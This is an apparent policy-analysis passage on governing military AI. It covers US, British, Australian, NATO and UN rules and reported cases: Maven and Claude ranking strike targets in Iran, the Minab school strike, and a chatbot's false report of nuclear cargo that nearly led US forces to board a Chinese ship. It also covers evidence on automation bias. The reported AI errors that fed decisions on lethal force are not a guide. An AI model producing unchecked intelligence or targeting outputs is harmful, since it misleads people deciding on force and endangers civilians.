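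The directive therefore has several of the triggers that a rolling framework needs, but its approvals never expire, and it relies heavily on the weapon's owner to notice and report changes. Its two-stage review is also poorly suited to frequent model updates, because "formal development" begins at a purchasing milestone or after a preliminary design review, and a monthly software update may have neither. If new models arrived every 30 days, program managers would have a strong incentive to seek a first approval broad enough to cover later versions.

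### The revision due in September 2026

NSPM-11 ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, due on 3 September 2026. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. No revised text appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it.

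The Pentagon is setting up a new headquarters to buy and use drones in large numbers. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 and that officials plan to choose its first permanent commander by 7 January. Her article does not mention a new directive, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. If the 2023 text is still in force, the command will have to decide which of its drones need senior review and which software updates count as substantial.

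### Gallego's questions and the Pentagon's position

A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the coming revision, as Vincent (2026), in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, reported. In his letter, Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough to analyse the risks and asked six questions, with answers due by 26 June:

1. How would the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or as a result of targeting recommendations from decision-support systems?
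2. Had the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries would exploit such incidents to undermine US access to allied territory?
3. How was it balancing rapid adoption against deliberate manipulation by an enemy?
4. What protected civilians in host countries?
5. Had allies been told about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory?
6. Which staff were working on preventing and responding to civilian harm?

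The second and third questions rest on the argument that an ally might close its airspace or bases after an American weapon killed its citizens. An adversary would then gain from causing such an incident, and could do so by deceiving a hastily fielded system that is easy to fool. This is plausible, though the letter gives no example of anyone trying it. A weak safeguard could therefore reduce US military power as well as lead to deaths, which counters the assumption that safeguards only slow a force down.

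The Pentagon says responsibility stays with people in the chain of command. In a statement to Bloomberg that month, an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is stricter than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons to select and strike targets. The statement describes current practice, which the Pentagon could change without changing the directive.

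Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. A new chapter envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Because the chapter concerns the future, it does not contradict the official's account of the present.

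### A minimum in statute, or policy alone

Supporters of legislation argue that the executive can rewrite or set aside its own policy. NSPM-11 ordered a rewrite in 90 days, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute. A law would also bind later administrations. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the proposed provisions, says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that current law is not keeping up with the technology and that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

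One argument for relying on policy alone is that circumstances vary widely. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a dozen missiles cannot approve every shot, but a staff planning a strike for tomorrow can examine each target, so a fixed statutory minimum might be too strict for the crew or too lax for the staff. Another is that definitions become outdated, and updating them is quicker when it doesn't take an act of Congress. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need updating but not replacing. Defenders of the present system can also point out that commanders already answer for unlawful attacks, but the threat of punishment does not give an officer more time or better information before an attack.

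The case for statute is strongest for duties that don't depend on a particular technology, such as keeping records, reporting accidents to Congress and deciding who may grant a waiver. It is weaker for the level of human judgment, which legislators have had as much trouble defining as the Pentagon has. A bill by Senator Chris Coons (U.S. Senate, 2026) divides the appropriate level of judgment into two grades. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 is for those that pose a moderate to high risk. The grades resemble the severity categories of MIL-STD-882E and would at least link human judgment to consequences. But almost any lethal weapon would fall into Level 2, so the grades would do little to distinguish among lethal weapons.

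### The defence authorization bill for 2027

Congress is considering rules on autonomy in the annual defence authorization bill, and the two chambers have taken different approaches. The Senate Armed Services Committee would put much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association, its text largely follows the bill by Coons and Senator Jack Reed and would:

- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force"
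- require that operators can supervise a system, intervene or end an engagement, and take manual control through a fail-safe
- require records of the data and logic behind target selection
- make the senior review a legal requirement
- set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch

The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so its text regulates these weapons without discouraging them. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a proposed ban on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban would make the directive's phrase binding, but NOTUS noted that the bill does not explain what such judgment would look like.

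The supervision requirement could also be weaker than it sounds. In S. 4682, one of the related bills before the U.S. Congress, it applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design", so a weapon designed to work out of contact might comply with no supervision at all. Records and an incident repository would be more certain improvements, since neither depends on the meaning of "appropriate". But the Senate bill would also add to the work of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

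The House would leave the content of the rules to the Pentagon. Section 1513 of its bill directs the department to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences the use of force, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The section before it orders a framework for bringing AI models into service rapidly. In July Representative Don Beyer proposed a stricter-sounding standard in a separate bill, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026). It would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility", which again depends on the word "appropriate".

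None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee approved its version by 18 to 9, but a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Senator Tim Kaine expects the bill and the defence spending legislation to be resolved together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. It is still unclear which AI provisions will survive.

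If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and Congress starts again under Democratic majorities. Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate's language is based, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, so similar provisions would probably return.

### Decision support falls outside the directive

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems and expressly excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, and autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A model that reads intelligence reports and lists targets for an officer is decision support, so the directive does not require senior review or testing for it. Other rules still apply, including the law of war and the assurance requirements of NSPM-11.

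The directive counts drawing an operator's attention to possible targets as a function of a semi-autonomous weapon system. Its rules on testing and tampering therefore apply to a model that does this inside a drone's control station, as part of the weapon, but not if the same model produces the same list on a server at headquarters and an officer passes the coordinates to a crew. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms, so it does not settle the cases in between.

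This matters for frontier models because most of their military uses so far are decision support. The hypothetical drone's recognition software could instead run at headquarters, searching drone footage and nominating launchers. An officer would approve each nomination, and a crew would fire a homing missile at the launcher. The missile would be semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target, so the directive would not require senior review at any point, even though the software would find and identify launchers just as it did in the drone.

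The officer can reject a doubtful nomination, but how much protection this provides depends on the workload. An officer who receives 300 nominations in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each, and less for the rest if some need a second look. The directive doesn't regulate the pace of nominations or the evidence on the screen. Its rule on substantially different algorithms doesn't apply to the headquarters software either, so the staff could install a new model every month without triggering a review under the directive.

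Gallego's first question was about this gap, and the House bill would address it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the bill would require the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The wording covers operational planning, target development, the choice of munition and recommendations to engage. The guidelines would therefore apply to the headquarters software, but the Pentagon would still decide how much testing the software needs and how much time officers should get to review each target.

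## British, Australian and international guidance on military AI

Britain's main rule on military AI covers decision support as well as weapons, including much that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to planning tools, software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, and language models in personnel work. It exempts common office assistants if their output carries little risk. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, but no version later than November 2024 appears to be public, and the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* still treats JSP 936 as the main UK framework in 2026.

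The text is less binding than it looks. Its cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that cannot yet comply are told to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Part 2, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not open to the general public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a research project with the ministry's laboratory, Dstl.

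### Who answers for a British system

Each of the ministry's main divisions, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that every AI project in the division has suitable assurance. All the major organisations have now done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each division's board must also send one of the ministry's most senior civil servants an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When a system moves from developers to users, the outgoing senior officer checks that the receiving organisation has people accountable for it, and the incoming officer must understand and accept the risk.

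An officer who oversees all the AI in the Army cannot watch how one brigade uses one model. JSP 936 therefore also requires every agreed context of use to have a statement of where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable. A rolling framework could adopt this rule and the handover rule as written. But the ministry declined to prescribe the roles below the senior officer, and it only recommends an ethics manager for large or ethically risky projects. The statement could name a brigade commander, a staff officer or a project manager in London, and JSP 936 doesn't specify how much time or information that person needs to refuse a recommendation.

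### Rating and escalation

Teams must give each use of AI an overall risk rating that combines impact and likelihood. The rating belongs to the use and not to the model, which suits a model that does many different jobs. It determines who must approve the use:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical and, as the table appears to be laid out, Severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
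| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or Minor | The division that owns the project, which may delegate |

The public text has no equivalent of the dollar figures and probabilities in MIL-STD-882E, so two teams could rate the same tool differently. A larger weakness is that teams rate the residual risk, which is what remains if every safeguard is in place and "working as intended". Suppose a targeting tool would be Critical without safeguards, but its designers rate it Moderate because they expect a reviewing officer to catch nine errors in ten. The decision then stays inside the division, and the officials who would decide on a Critical tool never see the case. If the officer is overloaded and catches only half the errors, five times as many get through as the rating assumed.

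JSP 936 gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", which includes strikes. But on the most natural reading, a team must refer such a project to the ministry's AI policy unit only if its ethical risk is already rated high enough for top-level ownership. An optimistic rating could therefore keep the project from both top-level owners and the unit. A framework that borrowed the British scale would have to measure how well the human check works before letting that check lower the risk rating.

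The rule on stopping a system is firmer. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of service until someone reviews it "at the appropriate level". A rolling framework could use that rule almost unchanged, but it would need to name the person who orders the withdrawal and set the bounds in advance.

### Records and new assessments

For components with a risk of Major or above, teams should record why they chose AI over existing technology. They must keep evidence for their decisions on risk, and every model must come with information on its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. Any document or image made with the help of AI must carry a statement that AI was used. This is useful for intelligence reports that many people handle, although the statement does not have to include the model's version.

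Teams must also document the provenance of all data used to train and test a system. The ministry can do this for a model it builds itself, but would struggle with a commercial frontier model because the laboratories do not disclose their full training data. JSP 936 allows "tailoring" where compliance is impossible, if the team assesses and manages the added risk. Most frontier models would presumably need tailoring to enter service, and the public text does not specify what evidence would make up for the missing records.

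Several events oblige a team to look again at a system:

| Event | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| The scope or outputs change materially, in a way that suggests a different risk | Carry out a new ethical risk assessment |
| The context of use changes | Re-examine how people exercise control and who is accountable |
| Someone reuses or retrains an existing model | Give the risk owner enough information on its errors and limits to understand the risk |
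| Developers update the AI | Test its existing behaviour as well as the new behaviour |
| The host system changes substantively, for instance with new processors | Demonstrate that performance is still satisfactory |

Suppose a British brigade uses a commercial model to read patrol reports and list enemy vehicles, and after two months the supplier replaces the model. Because the reports, the lists and the officers who read them stay the same, the brigade's staff could reasonably conclude that neither scope nor outputs have changed materially and skip the new ethical risk assessment. They would still have to repeat the old tests, and the risk owner would need to know the new version's weaknesses. These duties are more explicit than the American rule on "substantially different" algorithms, but they take effect only if somebody notices the replacement. The approval has no expiry date, so a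 brigade that missed the change could keep using the new model under the old approval until monitoring showed a problem.

JSP 936 addresses changes in enemy tactics through the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system has demonstrated acceptable performance. Teams must monitor whether the real environment still falls within it. If the enemy starts to deploy inflatable decoys that testers never showed the model, the system is operating outside the domain even though its software is the same. This is one of the document's most useful ideas for a rolling framework, but the ministry sets no schedule for the monitoring and asks only that it happen at a "contextually appropriate rate".

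Teams may also use a standard called "globally at least equivalent", under which AI that replaces a person or an older tool must perform at least as well overall. The standard could help a unit decide whether to accept an imperfect update. But an overall score can hide worse performance on a critical task, so a framework would have to apply the standard task by task.

JSP 936 requires teams to show that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside its domain, and to consider whether it should shut down safely or keep operating when it fails. Training must include situations in which staff have to return to older ways of working, but JSP 936 does not require anyone to measure how long that return takes.

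### Australia's policy and the commander with seconds to decide

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) is much shorter, at 11 pages. It expressly covers frontier models, in both combat and office work. It requires lawful use, adherence to five groups of principles, and controls in proportion to the likely consequences.

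The policy's best provision makes an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, answerable for each AI capability at its current stage, such as purchase or service. When a capability moves between stages, the department must document the transfer. Before handing over, the outgoing officer has to record and accept the risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the successor. The policy also calls for a clear chain of custody within the department. A rolling framework could adopt all of this as written, and it is stricter than the British text because it makes one official responsible for one capability. However, the policy has no risk scale, approval levels or list of changes that require a new assessment, and it does not specify how to prove which version of a model is in use.

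Critics object that the Australian policy sets principles but gives no operational standard to a commander who must act on an AI recommendation in seconds. The text supports this objection. Suppose the software on an Australian warship classifies an approaching aircraft as hostile and recommends a launch, and the officer on watch has eight seconds to decide. The policy requires that officer to exercise "informed judgement and care" and holds them accountable for the result, but it does not state what evidence should be on the screen, what level of confidence is required, or what to do if eight seconds are too few to check. The Accountable Officer may be a capability manager or design authority ashore who chose the arrangement years earlier.

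The department does not appear to have answered this criticism publicly. The closest thing to an answer is the policy's requirement for a "control model", which describes how the user and the AI interact and how people keep control throughout an operation. The Accountable Officer must choose a suitable control model and make sure users are trained for it, but the policy as written would let the officer comply by writing "human in the loop". It could have required each control model to state its own minimum time and evidence, and the action to take when either is missing. These minimums would need to be set for each control model because a single time limit for the whole department would meet the same objection as a fixed minimum in statute, that circumstances vary too much.

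### What NATO and the Political Declaration add

NATO members adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and mitigation of bias. Governability means people can detect unintended consequences and disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves. The principles mainly give allies a common vocabulary. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with them. In 2024 it was also supporting a NATO board's work on a certification standard, which would be more useful in practice than the principles to a force that receives a model from an ally.

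The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding. Its most useful addition concerns systems that keep changing after deployment, for which states should ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Australia presents its policy as implementing the declaration but has no equivalent clause. A few of the commitments in the two texts are specific enough to test:

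| Commitment | Text | A possible test | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | Both | Plant a fault and time the shutdown | The time allowed |
| Others can trace or audit how a system works | Both | Have an outsider reconstruct one recommendation from the records | Which records to keep, and for how long |
| Each capability has explicit, well-defined uses | Both | Compare the logs with the list of approved uses | How broad a use may be |
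| Updates do not degrade critical safety features | Declaration | Repeat the safety tests after every update | Which features are critical |

A rolling framework could use these four commitments as headings and fill in the last column for each mission. The declaration also calls for military personnel to exercise "appropriate care", but a tester cannot measure that.

The declaration's first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revision dropped that clause. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over such decisions. A framework could flatly prohibit delegating them to software. But the two presidents did not address AI that detects an apparent attack or advises a leader on the response, and they did not agree on a way to check compliance. Their statement also does not cover conventional weapons,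 where most of the disputed uses are.

### What states agreed in Geneva

Talks on conventional autonomous weapons are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons judged excessively injurious or indiscriminate. On 4 September 2026, its group of government experts adopted by consensus a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them to a preparatory meeting a week later. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript, the elements characterise autonomous weapons, affirm that the law of war applies to them, and require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with it. They also list measures for accountability and for reducing risk at each stage of a weapon's life. The group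 left open whether any agreement would be binding.

The chair's explanation of the characterisation is the most usable part. Just before the group adopted the report, according to another automatic UN transcript, he explained that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. He also distinguished between attacking a particular formation that the attackers have identified and letting the weapon choose targets within a category. Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction. A rolling framework could use the capability test to trigger a review. If an update lets a remotely piloted drone choose its own targets when it loses contact, the drone has gained the relevant capability, even if its makers regard that mode as a backup.

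The phrase "control and human judgment" is much less definite. The group's December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to a third United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. If states can agree to the same wording while holding such different views, engineers and commanders cannot work out from it what to do.

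In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended that any binding agreement prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. These rules are easier to apply than a general requirement to exercise judgment, because a tester could check a weapon's target list against them.

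The treaty's review conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Before it opened, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, also proposed negotiations. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference instead gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal nature, so it could still become a binding protocol.

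Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The new mandate goes further than another round of general discussion because it requires the experts to develop a text, but that text will cover autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems. If suppliers release a new model every three months, a force that adopts each one will change models about eight times during the experts' two-year mandate.

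## Frontier models in operations: targets in Iran and a false report about a Chinese ship

When the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, used AI decision-support software to find and rank targets. That spring, an analyst in a different command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, and US forces nearly boarded the ship because the answer was wrong. In both cases, the software informed people who decided whether to use force, so the cases help show how much protection human approval gives.

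### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

Palantir, a data analytics company, supplies Central Command's main targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, under a Pentagon contract worth $1.3 billion. Project Maven began with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, as the journalist Katrina Manson explained in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the platform now brings satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals onto one screen, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. One component is Claude, made by Anthropic, which has been in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Claude reportedly ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

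In outline, the reports suggest this sequence:

1. Intelligence agencies keep records of what stands at each site.
2. Maven combines the records with newer images and signals and proposes targets and weapons.
3. Claude ranks the targets and drafts the justifications.
4. Officers decide what to strike and when, and crews fire.

Errors can enter at any of these steps, and each step needs a different fix. For instance, a better language model would not correct an outdated record. It is not publicly known how often military lawyers rejected or rewrote Claude's drafts.

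Officials have described all this in more general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast quantities of information quickly and that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that Hegseth spoke of using "every tool of AI" against Iran. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, was more specific. He told Congress that AI tools rapidly lowered the classification of secret intelligence so that drone operators could receive it, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*.

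| Question | Official statements and data | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| What did the AI do? | Processed large volumes of information; lowered the classification of intelligence | Maven proposed targets and weapons; Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications |
| Who decided? | People, according to Cooper | People, though some of them relied too heavily on Maven |
| How many, and how fast? | 13,000 strikes in 38 days | About 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours |

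### How much time people had for each target

Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Military Times, also citing the Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates while US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. If the Military Times account is right, many of the targets may have come from plans officers made before the war.

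A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The Pentagon's figure of 13,000 strikes in 38 days averages about one every four minutes, but strikes and targets are not directly comparable because crews may hit one target several times. Kane and Chaudhry also cite the book *Project Maven* for a rate of 5,000 targets a day, or one every 17 seconds.

These intervals are not review times, because many people can review targets at once. The average review time is

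minutes per target = reviewers on duty × minutes in the period ÷ (targets × reviewers needed for each).

No public source gives the number of reviewers, so nobody outside the command can complete the calculation for Iran. If 20 people were on duty around the clock and each target needed one reviewer, each review could average 29 minutes. If each target needed three reviewers, each of them would have under ten minutes per target, or 2.4 minutes with only five people on duty. Staff may also have examined many targets in the weeks before the war, under much less pressure. But an early review only helps if somebody later confirms that the site has not changed.

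### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, including about 123 children, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

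The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. As The New Indian Express retells their account, an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as a military facility after it had separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, all visible from above. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision.

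Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports three more causes given by the same officials. They said the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians, and some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

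Palantir's answer and the officials' account could both be accurate. Staff were relying on the software for a check that Palantir did not consider the software's job, and it seems that nobody else had clearly been assigned it. A framework could close this gap with little effort by listing, for each system, which checks the software performs and which a named person must perform. Checking the age of the intelligence would be near the top of that list. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools that review the underlying intelligence again and look for reasons to disqualify a target.

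People disagree about whether to call this an AI failure. Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans were to blame for feeding Maven stale data. Tyler Saltsman, whose company EdgeRunner sells smaller models built for military work, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that "AI was wrong" because models train on old data. His explanation does not fit the published account, in which the error was in a database and retraining the model would not have corrected it. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, compared the strike with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which resulted from bad map information and involved no AI. Old records can lead to deadly strikes without AI, but Maven may have increased the number of such records a staff can act on in one day.

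A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Its report is not binding.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

CNN first reported the ship story on 18 September, citing four unnamed people familiar with the episode. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war, and "immediately set off alarm bells". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. The Western Journal attributes the story to the Department of War but quotes no statement from it.

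Later retellings, of which The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* is one of the fullest, give the following sequence:

1. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. Working from open sources and classified signals intelligence, the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme.
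3. The analyst used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake, and stopped.

CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. But without the model's name and version, outsiders cannot test whether it would make the same mistake again or find out whether other analysts are still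 using it.

The retellings also differ on how the chatbot got the secret material. The Indian Express reports that the analyst fed it in, which would mean the analyst had chosen the evidence and could have reread it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the system combined open sources with signals intelligence from government databases. If so, the software did the searching, and the analyst may never have looked at the intercepts behind the answer.

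TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that there is no public information on what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding. It is also unclear whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had added its own interpretation, or why officials took a second look. If a mandatory review before every boarding caught the error, a framework can rely on that review and copy it, but if one officer happened to have doubts, the next false report could get through.

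The kind of operation also helped, because a boarding takes hours to prepare and a commander can recall the aircraft. A missile strike based on the same report might have been over before anyone read the underlying intelligence.

The standard format made the mistake harder to notice. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the document as formatted like any other, so readers had no reason to be especially cautious. The British rule that documents made with AI must carry a label would have given them a reason. But if analysts come to use AI for most reports, most reports will carry the label and readers will stop noticing it. A list of the claims that only the chatbot supports would be more useful than a general label.

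One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Others said that AI had put pressure on analysts to publish faster, and that younger analysts in particular tend to trust the tools without questioning them enough, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Lynch says a chatbot was the wrong tool because nobody had designed it for targeting. If so, a framework that covers only targeting systems would have missed this case.

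### When approval amounts to authority

A person who approves an operation needs the power to stop it, time to check it, a duty to do so, and some evidence other than the software's own answer.

| What the person needs | The school in Minab | The Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | Yes, on Cooper's general account | Yes; officials stopped the boarding |
| Evidence that could contradict the software | It existed, but not in the targeting database | It existed, but officials examined it late |
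| Time | The order for a massive assault cut it short | Just enough |
| A personal duty to check | Not publicly established | Not publicly established |

Whoever approved the school as a target could have said no, so Cooper's statement about final authority may be accurate. But if that person saw only a database entry, a recommendation drawn from it and a legal draft written to match, all three contained the same mistake. The officials in the ship case had the same formal power from the start, but it became effective only when they went back to the intelligence itself.

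In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue more generally that such software shapes a decision before any person is involved, by choosing what to show and in what order. Staff officers have always done this for generals, and no commander personally inspects the photographs behind every target, but a general can ask a staff officer how they know something and expect the answer to describe what the officer did. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that language models may fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. Questioning the model is therefore a poor substitute for checking its sources.

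### Experiments on checking automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) describes a well-known experiment in which students watched a set of gauges during a simulated flying task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced when something needed attention. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong. Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent. When the aid told students to do something that the gauges contradicted, they did it about 65 percent of the time.

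Professional experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 percent of scans when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82 percent to about 46 percent.

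In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to military work: identifying aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. A one-hour introduction to a new tool might therefore make its users worse at checking it.

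None of these experiments tested trained military staff using a frontier model, and the participants in the last were members of the public. The experiments are much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a targeting cell. Expectations may also matter, since Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that operators more readily accept outputs that fit what they already believe. In a war about Iran's nuclear programme, a report of nuclear components on a ship in the Middle East would have fitted those expectations very well.

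### How many errors get past the reviewers

A simple sum shows why the quality of checking matters. If a system makes *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them are wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, the number that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Take 1,000 recommendations of which 10 percent are wrong, and reviewers who catch 60 percent of the errors. There are 100 errors, the reviewers catch 60 and 40 pass. These are illustrative values, not estimates for Iran, but they make it possible to see what happens when one of them changes:

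| Change | Errors that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Reviewers hurry and catch only 30 percent | 70 |
| A second reviewer catches 60 percent of what the first missed | 16 |
| The second reviewer relies on the same faulty record and catches nothing more | 40 |
| A better model halves the errors, but reviewers trust it more and catch only 20 percent | 40 |
| The same system makes 5,000 recommendations | 200 |

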